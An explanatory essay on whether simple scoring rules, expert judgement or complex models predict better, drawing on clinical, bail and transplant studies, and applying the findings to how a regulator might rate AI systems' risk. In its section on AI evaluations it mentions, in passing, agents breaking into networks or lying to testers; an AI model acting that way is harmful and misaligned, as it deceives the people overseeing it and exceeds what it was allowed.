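A "model of the judge" is an equation that imitates a judge's predictions. It did better than the judge in all five studies, probably because, unlike people, an equation is consistent. But equations with random weights, where only the direction of each weight was fixed in advance, did about as well as these models on average. The judges' sense of how much each fact mattered therefore seems to have added little.

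Experts were useful for choosing the facts and knowing whether each one raised or lowered the predicted outcome. In one study that Dawes cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored several features, and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but an equation using their feature scores did predict survival.

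Dawes found little sign that averages were hiding a few outstanding judges. Only 5 of the 29 clinical psychologists in the first study beat equal weights, and none beat regression. Bankers were more accurate in absolute terms. When 43 loan officers judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, they classified about 74% of the firms correctly on average. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified about 80% correctly, and only nine of the officers did better.

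### Why equal weights survive small samples

Suppose two uncorrelated facts, measured on a common scale, predict an outcome, and the best weights for them are 1 and 2. Scores using those weights correlate at 0.95 with scores using equal weights. If the best weights give a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, equal weights give about 0.47. The loss is smaller when the two facts are correlated, as grades and test scores often are. If the correlation between them is 0.5, equal weights give a correlation of 0.49 with the outcome. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum", meaning that accuracy hardly changes as the weights move away from the best ones.

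Adding up several weak predictors can also produce a fairly good one. If *n* facts on a common scale have an average correlation of *a* with the outcome and *b* with each other, their sum has a correlation with the outcome of

*na* / √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*b*)

Three facts with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.2 give 0.44, which is much better than any of them would do alone.

Regression, by contrast, has to estimate its weights, and in a small sample it will overfit. The Illinois study had 90 students and 10 facts about each. Regression achieved 0.69 on the students used to fit it but only 0.57 on new ones, slightly below the 0.60 for equal weights, which need no fitting. Dawes says regression needs perhaps 15 or 20 cases per predictor before it does better than equal weights, and the Illinois study had nine. The study of psychosis and neurosis had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or about 78 patients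 per score, and there regression beat equal weights by 0.46 to 0.34.

Equal weighting has conditions. Someone must know the direction of each effect, and the facts must be on a common scale. Otherwise, test scores between 500 and 800 would outweigh grades between 3.0 and 4.0. Each fact's effect should also have the same direction whatever the values of the others. But the relationship need not be a simple sum. In the ellipse experiment, the true value came from multiplying size, shape and shade in pairs, and an equally weighted sum still achieved 0.97.

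Even a large sample may not be enough if the world keeps changing. In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) reports that DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal estimated that an investor choosing among 50 assets would need five centuries of data before supposedly optimal weights reliably beat an equal split. Harford regards the simple rule as a strong baseline, which a more elaborate method may or may not beat.

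### When nobody can measure the outcome

Regression is impossible without a record of outcomes. Dawes points out that a graduate school would like to predict a student's fulfilment over a whole career, but nobody can define that precisely, and observing it would take at least 20 years. The school still has a fair idea that intelligence and past achievement help. He argues that it should add up the measures it has instead of relying on an overall impression.

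His practical example is a 1974 dispute over police ammunition in Denver. The police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker, while opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Both sides had turned to ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and arrived at three criteria: stopping power, risk of serious injury, and risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on each criterion. Since the policymakers could not agree on how to weight the criteria, Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use, and the city council and the other parties accepted it.

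This shows that equal weights can settle an argument, and that they separate questions of value from questions of fact. It is much weaker evidence that they predict well. Dawes notes that only eight bullets were worth considering, because each of the rest had a rival that matched or beat it on every count. He adds that any set of weights would have picked one of the eight. Nobody checked the scores against later shootings. To make his general case, he extrapolates from predictions that researchers could check to ones they could not, which will matter a good deal for AI catastrophes.

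### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for letting an expert overrule a formula. In his example, an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but someone then learns that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Nobody would stick to 84%. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but there are many kinds of rare event, and together they could affect a lot of cases.

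Grove and Meehl reply that any difference in overall accuracy between an expert and a formula must come from the cases in which they disagree, since they are right equally often when they agree. If experts were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would be more accurate overall. The studies show that they generally aren't, so experts who depart from the formula must be wrong at least as often as they are right.

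This does not fully settle the matter, as Grove and Meehl acknowledge. Experts sometimes disagree with a formula because they have noticed an exceptional fact, such as a broken leg, and sometimes because they weigh the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. Suppose an expert and a formula disagree on 200 yes-or-no predictions. In 20 of them the expert has noticed an exceptional fact and is right 18 times. In the other 180 the expert is right 72 times. Overall, the formula is right 110 times and the expert 90. But following the expert in those 20 cases and the formula in the rest would give the right answer 126 times, more than following either one throughout.

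It is hard to tell the 20 from the 180 beforehand. Meehl's example works because anyone can see the cast and knows what it prevents. Parole boards and admissions committees seldom have such a firm basis for their overrides. Grove and Meehl suggest that experts should set a high bar for overriding, although they knew of no study that had tested this. For an AI system with a reassuring score, news that thieves had just copied its weights would clear that bar, but a reviewer's feeling that the developer is unusually careful would not.

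### Where experts hold their own

The evidence from medical diagnosis is much less favourable to formulas. In *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015) reviewed 31 studies that compared doctors' judgement with a formula, such as the Wells score, on the same patients. The studies tested every formula on patients outside the group used to build it. Sanders and colleagues compared how many patients each method cleared of disease and how many of those patients turned out to have it.

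The formula did not do better than the doctors on both measures in any of the 46 comparisons. In 36 of them, it missed a similar share of disease. Of those, it cleared more patients than the doctors in 9, about as many in 17, and fewer in 10. The formula missed more disease in another 8 comparisons, and in the remaining 2 it missed less but raised more false alarms.

Part of the explanation is that the two sides used different thresholds. In a study of 8,138 patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung, a formula called the PERC rule cleared 24% of the patients, while doctors cleared 67%. Of the patients the rule cleared, 1.3% had a clot, compared with 3.0% of those the doctors cleared. The rule was more cautious, so these figures don't show whether it would have done better or worse than the doctors at the same level of caution.

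The doctors also rarely relied on unaided judgement. In 33 of the comparisons they recorded their findings on a structured form, and in another five they could see the formula's result. A structured form directs attention to the relevant signs, which is part of what a formula does. In addition, 27 of the 31 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. In some studies of ankle injuries, doctors knew that every patient would get an X-ray anyway, which made it easy to say that one was unnecessary. Sanders and colleagues contrast these with a randomised trial in which emergency doctors who decided for themselves X-rayed 99.6% of patients, while those who applied the formula X-rayed 79%.

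Experiments by Lin and colleagues help to show when people can predict as well as formulas. Dressel and Farid had found that people recruited online predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts. Lin and colleagues repeated that study with 645 online participants, who each read 50 short descriptions of real offenders and estimated how likely each offender was to reoffend. The researchers varied how much information the descriptions contained, how common reoffending was, and whether participants learned after each answer if they had been right.

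The earlier result held under the original conditions, with feedback, five facts per person and a reoffending rate of 48%. Participants were right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. But for violent crime, with a rate of 11%, COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and only 60% without it, because they kept overestimating the risk even though the instructions included the rate. Part of COMPAS's advantage here does not reflect an ability to identify who will reoffend, since predicting that nobody would reoffend would also have been right 89% of the time.

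Rankings are a better test. Participants ranked one group of people on probation by risk, using ten additional facts about each person, such as their employment and drug use, but without feedback. The half they ranked as riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The riskiest half contained 74% in the ranking by LSI-R, a standard checklist, and 80% in the ranking by a regression. The extra facts improved the regression's ranking but barely improved the participants', which fits Dawes's view that people struggle to combine many facts at once. The participants were lay people, so judges might have done better or worse. But judges also seldom find out what happened to the people they released, and a panel ruling on a new AI system would have even fewer past cases to learn from.

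Nurses in an emergency department get much more practice. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) compared nurses' judgement with five public scores across 361,927 visits to a hospital in Rome. The nurses sorted patients into levels of urgency, which the researchers reduced to three. These levels had an AUC of 0.872 for predicting death or admission to intensive care within 24 hours. The best score, ViEWS, had an AUC of 0.875, a difference that could easily be chance. The other four, including NEWS and MEWS, did worse than the nurses.

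The nurses' top category caught about 60% of the patients who died or needed intensive care, with five false alarms for each correct one. ViEWS gave more than eight false alarms per correct one when catching the same share. This is an impressive result for human judgement, but it is not a fair test in Meehl's sense, because the nurses could see how ill a patient looked and hear about the symptoms, whereas the scores used mainly vital signs. Nurses may also have influenced the outcome, since a patient marked as an emergency may be more likely to get an intensive care bed. When Bonadia and colleagues separated the two outcomes, the nurses beat every score at predicting intensive care but beat only MEWS at predicting death.

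Even specialists can predict little better than chance. In *Machine-Learning Models Outperform Clinicians in Predicting Postnatal Growth Failure* (2026), nine specialists in newborn care tried to predict which very small babies would fail to grow properly. Their AUC was 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. Their agreement with one another was also low, with a kappa of 0.22.

### Beating experts is not the same as beating complex models

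Formulas often beat unaided judgement and usually at least match it. This does not show that a regulator should prefer simple formulas to complex ones, because Grove and Meehl counted a win for any "mechanical" method as a win for the formula, and those methods ranged from a cut-off on a single measurement to early forms of artificial intelligence. Weighted equations gave the best results in their review, while unweighted sums did not seem to work as well. Dawes's own table shows the same pattern where data were plentiful. Measuring how much accuracy a simple score gives up requires testing it against complex models on the same cases.

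Opaque models can beat experts too. *Multimodal deep learning model for prediction of prognosis* (2025) compared a neural network with four doctors at predicting outcomes for 106 patients with inflammation of the brain or spinal cord. The network was right about 94 patients, and the best doctor, a senior neurologist, was right about 88. The margin is small, and the published error rates imply that 83 of the patients had the same outcome, so predicting that outcome for every patient would have beaten the other three doctors. All four doctors improved when they could see the network's predictions. The senior neurologist then got 92 right, two fewer than the network alone.

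## How much accuracy does a simple score give up?

Dawes's equal weights and the regressions they rivalled are both simple by current standards. To measure how much accuracy a simple score loses, researchers have to compare a score that a person can work out by hand with a model that can use hundreds of inputs, on the same cases. They have done this many times with patients, defendants and borrowers. The loss is usually small but is large for some problems, and its size depends heavily on how noisy the outcome is.

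### Building a points score

*Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2020) describes a method called "select, regress and round". It needs past cases with known outcomes, each described by yes-or-no facts such as whether a defendant is under 21.

In the "select" step, a computer adds facts to the model one at a time, each time picking the one that most improves the fit, and stops at a number fixed in advance, such as five. In the "regress" step, it fits a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the facts into a probability. A penalty shrinks the weaker weights, sometimes to zero. The "round" step rescales the weights so that the largest has a chosen size *M*, such as 3, and rounds each to a whole number:

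points for a fact = round(*M* × its weight / the largest weight, ignoring signs)

Suppose the regression gives four facts the weights 1.2, 0.7, −0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying each by 3/1.2 gives 3, 1.75, −1.25 and 0.25, which round to 3, 2, −1 and 0. The fourth fact drops out, and anyone can add up the points for the other three.

Jung and colleagues applied the recipe to 165,000 non-violent cases from a large American city to predict which defendants would miss a court date if released before trial. Their first version used five facts and gave three points for unstable housing. Those points may be statistically justified, but they would count against poorer defendants. After talking to experts in the prosecutor's office, they kept only age and past missed court dates. The objection was easy to raise because the housing item and its three points were visible in the score.

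In the final version, defendants get 3 points if they are 18 to 20, 2 if they are 21 to 30, 1 if they are 31 to 50, and none if they are older. One missed court date adds 2 points, and two or more add 3. A 35-year-old who has missed one date scores 3, which corresponds to a risk of about 20%. A 25-year-old with the same record scores 4. If the court releases everyone who scores below 3.5 and sets bail for the rest, only the older defendant is released without bail.

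This two-fact rule did almost exactly as well as a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) that used all 64 available facts. The result is partly an estimate, because the rule would release some people for whom judges had set bail, and nobody knows whether those people would have missed court. But the estimated share of missed court dates stayed between about 12% and 14% whichever judge's cases the researchers used, including judges whose decisions agreed with the rule nearly 80% of the time.

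### A medical score worked by hand

NEWS, the public hospital score, has the same form, but a committee of clinicians set its points. A nurse takes seven observations and looks up the points for each. Here is the calculation for an invented patient.

| Observation | Patient's value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 1 |
| Receiving extra oxygen | no | 0 |
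| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 mmHg | 1 |
| Pulse per minute | 104 | 1 |
| Consciousness | alert | 0 |
| **Total** | | **6** |

A total of 5 triggers an urgent review and a total of 7 triggers an emergency response, so this patient needs an urgent review.

The table also shows where a score like this loses information. If the patient's breathing speeds up from 22 to 24 breaths a minute, the total stays at 6, but one more breath a minute raises it to 7 and triggers the emergency response. The score also gives a fast pulse the same point whether or not the patient has a fever, though a doctor might interpret the two cases differently. A complex model can use the exact values and learn such combinations.

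### Simple rules against random forests

Jung and colleagues built points scores for 21 public datasets, on subjects from credit approval to breast tumours. Scores that used at most five facts, with points between −3 and 3, had an average AUC of 0.87. Logistic regressions that used every available fact, 20 on average, did no better, but random forests reached 0.92.

Rounding the weights reduced performance by less than 0.01, and adding more facts to a regression barely improved it. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the random forests' ability to learn curves and combinations, though they also had the advantage of using exact values, while the scores used only "low", "medium" or "high". When Jung and colleagues gave an optimisation program up to six hours per dataset to find the best whole-number weights, its rules were correct 86% of the time, the same as their own rules.

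Jung and colleagues consider the gap between the points score's 0.87 and the random forest's 0.92 smaller than one might have expected. But the points score still makes about 60% more ranking errors. Out of every 100 pairs of one positive and one negative case, it puts 13 in the wrong order, while the random forest puts 8 in the wrong order. The choice of datasets may also favor simple rules, since the researchers included only problems that a person could plausibly learn to solve from the given facts, and left out image recognition.

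### Regression against machine learning in medicine

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of medical comparisons. It covers 71 studies, published in 2016 and 2017, that built both a logistic regression and a machine-learning model for the same clinical prediction. The machine-learning models were mostly decision trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines.

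The studies contained 282 usable comparisons of AUC. Christodoulou and colleagues checked each for five possible sources of bias, such as giving the two models different predictors or testing a model on data used to develop it. If any of the five was present or unclear, they rated the comparison at high risk of bias.

In the 137 comparisons with a high risk of bias, machine learning outperformed regression by 0.34 on a logit scale, ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), which stretches out the values near 1. That is roughly the difference between an AUC of 0.80 and one of 0.85. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the difference was 0.00. The apparent advantage of machine learning was thus limited to the less reliable comparisons. One likely reason is that a flexible model gains more than a regression does when test data leak into its development.

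The review's title is a little stronger than its data justify. In the low-bias comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in logit AUC runs from −0.18 to 0.18, so if regression had an AUC of 0.80, machine learning could have an AUC anywhere from 0.77 to 0.83. The studies were also small by current standards, with a median of 1,250 patients, and only 3 of the 26 that used neural networks are known to have used more than one hidden layer. A logistic regression is also not necessarily simple. The median study considered 19 predictors, and a regression on that many with unrounded weights is easy to publish and rerun but tedious to calculate by hand.

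In 56 of the 71 studies, the researchers did not address calibration, so a regulator can't use the review to judge which kind of model gives more trustworthy probabilities.

### Six warning scores on the same patients

With much more data, a complex model can be more accurate than simple scores, as eCART was among the hospital scores that Edelson and colleagues compared. Of the roughly 363,000 hospital stays in their data, 16,693 ended in a death on the ward or a transfer to intensive care. The warning times below are medians, with each score's threshold set to give about the same rate of false alarms as a NEWS total of 7.

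| Score | Access | AUC | Warning time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | proprietary | 0.895 | 11 |
| NEWS2 | public | 0.831 | 6 |
| NEWS | public | 0.829 | 8 |
| Rothman Index | proprietary | 0.828 | 0 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | proprietary | 0.808 | 1 |
| MEWS | public | 0.757 | 5 |

eCART's lead of 0.066 over NEWS is not much bigger than the random forests' lead in Jung's datasets, but in a hospital it adds up. When Edelson and colleagues set eCART's threshold to catch about the same share of deteriorating patients as a NEWS total of 5, eCART missed 66 more deteriorations than NEWS but raised the alarm for 41,540 fewer patients, or about one stay in nine. Staff who get fewer false alarms are more likely to take the real ones seriously. At the higher threshold, eCART caught 1,473 more deteriorations than NEWS while flagging 4,809 fewer patients.

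Edelson and Churpek helped develop eCART, so an independent replication would be useful. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of complexity, because eCART uses laboratory results as well as vital signs, and a simple score that used the same laboratory results might close some of the gap. Even so, eCART performed best at all seven hospitals, and a difference this large is hard to dismiss. The Rothman Index, also proprietary, had about the same AUC as NEWS but gave far less warning at the higher threshold.

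### The INSEAD study

Researchers tested simple and opaque models on nearly 100 datasets. Their article for managers, INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, reports that a company could use a simple model for almost 70% of the datasets without sacrificing accuracy. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) repeats the figure.

The study compared black boxes with simple models on 90 datasets, limiting the simple models to seven elements, such as seven rules or seven coefficients. The best black box beat the best simple model on 62 datasets (69%), and the simple model did at least as well on the other 28. These results contradict the popular version of the finding unless small losses count as no loss.

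The simple models lost little accuracy on most datasets but a great deal on a few, so the average loss is a poor guide to any particular problem. The comparison also favoured the black boxes. For each dataset, the researchers picked the best model of each kind after seeing the test results. They chose from three simple methods and up to six black-box ones, so the black boxes had more chances to come out ahead by luck.

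The study found a wider accuracy gap between simple models and black boxes on datasets where no straight line could separate the two classes, and a narrower gap where the data contained a lot of noise or irrelevant information. Where black boxes were more accurate, a simple model could sometimes recover part of the loss by learning to imitate the black box's predictions. Simple models trained this way did better on average than those trained on the real outcomes, perhaps because the black box had already filtered out some noise. A regulator could therefore use a complex model to design a checklist and publish only the checklist, which outsiders could test without the complex model.

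### Newer interpretable models

Recent work has widened the choice of models that people can follow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. The methods that tended to predict quantities best were explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate curve for each input, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. For yes-or-no outcomes, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics gave little help in choosing one.

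Both tasks come up in AI risk modelling. A modeller who wants the expected damage from cyber attacks is predicting a quantity, while a regulator who asks if a system will cause serious harm wants a yes-or-no prediction. For yes-or-no predictions, the results suggest trying several kinds of simple model before choosing one. They don't show how much accuracy simple models give up, because Billa and colleagues compared the interpretable methods only with one another. Some of these methods are also interpretable without being simple. A person can inspect each of a boosting machine's curves, but adding up 30 of them by hand would be tedious.

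*Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) presents a kind of decision tree that deals with the most dangerous cases first. Along any path, cases that exit earlier have a higher predicted risk than those that exit later. On a clinical dataset and many public ones, these trees matched or beat other interpretable models, often with fewer questions for the high-risk cases. This would suit a regulator with a small staff, which could identify the worst systems after two or three questions.

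### Why noise leaves room for simple models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a co-author of both *Falling Trees* and the attempt to rebuild COMPAS, thinks there is a general reason why a simple model can do nearly as well as a complex one. Her argument relies on the Rashomon set, which is all the models of a given kind that are nearly as accurate as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

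If the best model has an error of *L*, the Rashomon set contains every model with an error of at most (1 + *ε*)*L*, where *ε* is a small tolerance. If the best model is wrong 30% of the time and *ε* is 0.1, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 33% of the time.

An invented example shows how noise helps a simple model get into the set. A complex model captures the true pattern exactly, while a simple one departs from it in 5% of cases. If outcomes always follow the pattern, the complex model is never wrong and the simple one is wrong 5% of the time, so the simple model is outside the set for any *ε*. Now suppose chance reverses 30% of the outcomes. The complex model is wrong 30% of the time. The simple model is wrong in 30% of the cases where it follows the pattern and 70% of those where it doesn't, for a total of

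0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.32

The gap has shrunk from five percentage points to two, and the simple model is now inside the set. It would also be hard to tell from a test on 200 new cases which model is more accurate. They would disagree on about ten cases, and the complex model would typically be right on seven of those and the simple one on three, a difference that could easily be luck.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains more generally why simple models can be about as accurate as complex ones. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so complex models do worse on new data. Modellers respond by using simpler kinds of model, and within those, a larger share perform about equally well. A large set of good models is then likely to include some very simple ones, because a complicated function usually has a simpler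 one close to it.

Rudin came to this view through a project, begun in 2007, to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. The data included dispatchers' typed notes and records of cables dating back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could understand the regression, and their comments helped her team find faults in the data, which made the predictions more accurate.

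The argument requires enough noise to produce a large set of models, and simple models that can approximate the complex ones. When either condition fails, the best simple model may be clearly worse. Hospital deterioration is a noisy outcome, yet no public score in Edelson's comparison came close to eCART's accuracy. Someone also has to find the good simple model. Breiman believed that accuracy and simplicity conflict. Rudin replies that he was judging decision trees by CART, his own 1984 method, which picks each split without searching for the best tree overall. Modern programs can find much better small trees in minutes.

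A large Rashomon set also creates a problem for regulators. The models in it are about equally accurate overall but can disagree about individual cases, so two defensible models might give the same AI system opposite ratings. A regulator would then need some reason besides accuracy to choose between them.

### Rudin's proposed rule

In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement published on a US Senate website, Rudin proposes a legal ban on using black boxes for decisions that deeply affect someone's life, unless nobody can construct an equally accurate interpretable model. The ban would cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. It would apply only when outcomes are uncertain and the data is tabular, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. She would allow exceptions for models that are always right or whose answers people can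 easily check.

Of the hospital scores, the Epic Deterioration Index would fail the rule, because NEWS is more accurate and a nurse can calculate it. eCART would pass, at least until someone built an interpretable model that matched its accuracy. COMPAS would also fail if INSEAD Knowledge is right that a model using only age and criminal history is just as accurate.

Rudin's rule is hard to apply because a vendor who wants to use a black box would have to show that no equally good interpretable model is possible, and a failed search doesn't prove that. In 2018 the lending-score company FICO and several universities held a competition to predict loan defaults. They asked entrants to build a black box and explain it, because they didn't think an interpretable model could be accurate. According to Rudin, later algorithms found models for the same data that fit on an index card and are as accurate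 as deep learning. A regulator applying her rule in 2018 would probably have approved the black box.

Rudin's claim that interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes for tabular data is too broad. It is true of many datasets, but the 21 that Jung studied and the 90 in the INSEAD study include plenty where the black box was more accurate. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as simple, since Rudin includes models with curves and optimised trees that neither study tested. The objection doesn't undermine the rule, which makes an exception whenever the black box is more accurate.

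### Who gets the next liver

Transplant authorities have faced something close to a regulator's choice, since they must adopt one official model for everyone and people die if it ranks patients badly. Since 2002 the United States has used a public formula called MELD to decide who is most urgently in need of a liver. It estimates the risk of death within three months, originally from three blood measurements:

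MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

The INR measures how slowly the blood clots. For a patient with a bilirubin of 3 mg/dL, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL, the four terms are about 4.2, 4.5, 1.7 and 6.4, which gives a score of 17. The logarithms require a calculator, but any patient can check the result. Researchers could also see that creatinine understates kidney disease in women, so women were ranked too low. A revision introduced in 2023 gives them extra points.

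In 2019 Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues published OPOM, an alternative to MELD that uses machine-learned decision trees to predict whether a patient will die or have to leave the waiting list within three months. They simulated the American allocation system and estimated that there would be about 418 fewer deaths a year under OPOM than under MELD. That would be a large loss of life from using a simple formula, but the figure is simulated. Some of the benefit may also have come from dropping the extra points that officials awarded to some groups in the MELD system, such as patients with liver cancer, and not from the trees' better predictions. The United States has kept MELD and revised it.

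Britain chose a more complex model, the Transplant Benefit Score, in 2018. It uses 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor to estimate how much longer the patient would live with the donor's liver than without it. It counts only survival within the next five years. In a 2024 essay, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues argued that this puts younger patients at a disadvantage. A 30-year-old who might gain 40 years from a transplant gets credit for at most five, while an older patient, who is more likely to die soon without one, can easily score higher.

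A more accurate model of five-year survival would have the same fault, because the fault comes from what the designers chose to predict. A three-item checklist could have it too, although people might notice it sooner there than among 28 inputs. An AI risk model that counted only harm in the first year after release could be very accurate and still favour systems whose dangers develop slowly.

### Where complex models win

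Nobody has built a points score that recognises faces. A single pixel or sound sample means almost nothing by itself, so a model that works from images, recordings or text has to learn which combinations matter. INSEAD Knowledge accepts that a black box may be the only feasible option for face detection, driverless cars, finding toxic content and generative AI.

Rudin agrees that these problems need very complex models, and she attributes the difference to noise. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, so the right answer is certain and a good classifier should find it more than 99% of the time. But even someone who knows everything in a released prisoner's file can't be certain whether the prisoner will commit another crime. Christodoulou and colleagues similarly observe that machine learning tends to do well where the signal is strong compared with the noise, as in handwriting recognition,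 and that this is seldom true of clinical prediction. Rudin adds that a complex model need not be opaque. Her group has built neural networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of typical examples, and show the user those comparisons.

Weather forecasting is a harder case for the argument from noise, because the weather is uncertain and complex models still dominate. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that GraphCast, a neural network trained on about four decades of weather records, beat Europe's leading physics-based forecast on roughly 90% of 1,380 measures. That forecast also came from a simulation far too large to run by hand. Forecasters have dense measurements from the whole planet and can check every prediction within days, two advantages that are rare elsewhere.

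### Which kind of data do AI evaluations produce?

AI evaluations produce both kinds. The raw evidence is mostly text, such as transcripts of an AI agent trying to break into a network, the code it wrote, or reports of past incidents. A single test can produce more of it than a person could read. Many of the questions evaluators ask about this text have fairly definite answers, such as whether the agent got into the network or lied to the tester. This work resembles image recognition, and complex models, including other AI systems, are likely to do it much better than any checklist.

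The data for a deployment decision are more like a spreadsheet, with a row for each AI system and columns for benchmark scores, safeguards, access to tools and so on. The outcome to predict, serious harm in the world, is noisy because it depends on attackers, defenders and luck. Rudin's argument suggests that a simple model should do well here.

The sample is also small. In the invented example, 20 of 200 AI systems caused harm. If the vendor's software used 300 measurements, it would have 0.07 harmful cases per measurement, compared with a median of 8 events per predictor and a minimum of 0.3 among the studies in Christodoulou's review. She and her colleagues cite research suggesting that machine learning needs more data than regression, and they criticise many of the studies for having too little. A vendor who claimed a large gain in accuracy from such a small sample would need very good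 evidence from new cases.

A regulator could therefore have complex models read the transcripts and record specific findings, such as "the agent obtained administrator access in 7 of 20 attempts", then use a short public rule to combine the findings into a rating. The psychiatrists' rating scale and the Hodgkin's biopsies had this structure, with doctors doing the reading. Only the rule would be simple, and an error in reading the transcripts would still affect the rating. But people can check a finding like "7 of 20" by reading a sample of the transcripts, which is much easier than checking an overall risk score from the same complex model.

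## Can a secret model's claimed accuracy be trusted?

eCART's lead over NEWS came from a test of both scores on the same patients. Vendors often offer much less than that, perhaps a single AUC from their own data. A regulator who sets such a figure beside the tested performance of a simple model is comparing a claim with a result. Outsiders have checked claims of this kind in hospitals and courts, and have tried to do so for the risk scores attached to homes. Some of the claims held up and others failed badly.

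### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose records software runs in more than half of American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's sepsis risk from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83.

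*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, and found an AUC of 0.63. This means that in about 37 of every 100 pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the higher risk score to the patient without sepsis. Epic's own figures imply 17 to 24.

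Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With the threshold at 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of them. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases (33%) and missed the other 1,709. That is better than chance, since alerts for a random 18% of patients would have caught only 18% of the cases. But just 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the sepsis patients the model caught. It caught only 183 whose antibiotics were late or missing.

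Epic disputed the study. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes a company statement that the threshold was too low for ordinary ward staff and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Epic also pointed out that those 183 patients might otherwise have gone unnoticed. The objection to the threshold somewhat weakens the finding about false alarms, although the study's threshold of 6 was within the range Epic recommended. The AUC is unaffected because it doesn't depend on any threshold.

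Epic's better objection, which Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* also records, was that the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic's developers had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each one from when a clinician acted on it. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, agreed that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own terms. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explains that the model had learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. So Epic's figure may have been honest but of little use to a hospital. A regulator who reads "AUC 0.83" in a vendor's brochure needs to ask what the vendor counted as a case and how it dated each one.

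### Looking over the doctor's shoulder

The timing mattered even more than the 2021 study suggested. The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. A model can then score well by using the doctor's own suspicion.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this contributed. Using 77,582 stays at the same hospital, they calculated the AUC three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. For comparison, they built a basic regression that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits, but nothing a clinician had ordered.

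| Scores included | Epic Sepsis Model | Basic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | no figure |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Until staff first ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The same model on the same patients can therefore have an AUC of 0.87 or 0.47. For a patient whose sepsis nobody has spotted, the last row is the one that matters, and there Epic's model did no better than chance. Part of the drop occurs because less information is available early in a stay. The basic regression also got worse, but by less, which suggests that Epic's model relied more heavily on doctors' suspicions.

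None of this was due to complexity, since the first version was a penalised logistic regression, a kind of model that researchers often publish. Epic told Jercich that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model, but other people did not. The researchers could still measure its performance without the formula, because the hospital had the scores and a record of what happened to the patients.

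### How leakage inflates a result

The antibiotics are an example of data leakage, in which a model gets information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. Sometimes the leak is an input that partly records the outcome. If the vendor in the opening example had included "emergency fixes since release" among its several hundred measurements, its model would seem very accurate when tested on 200 old AI systems but would be useless for an unreleased one. In other cases, information from the test data gets into the training.

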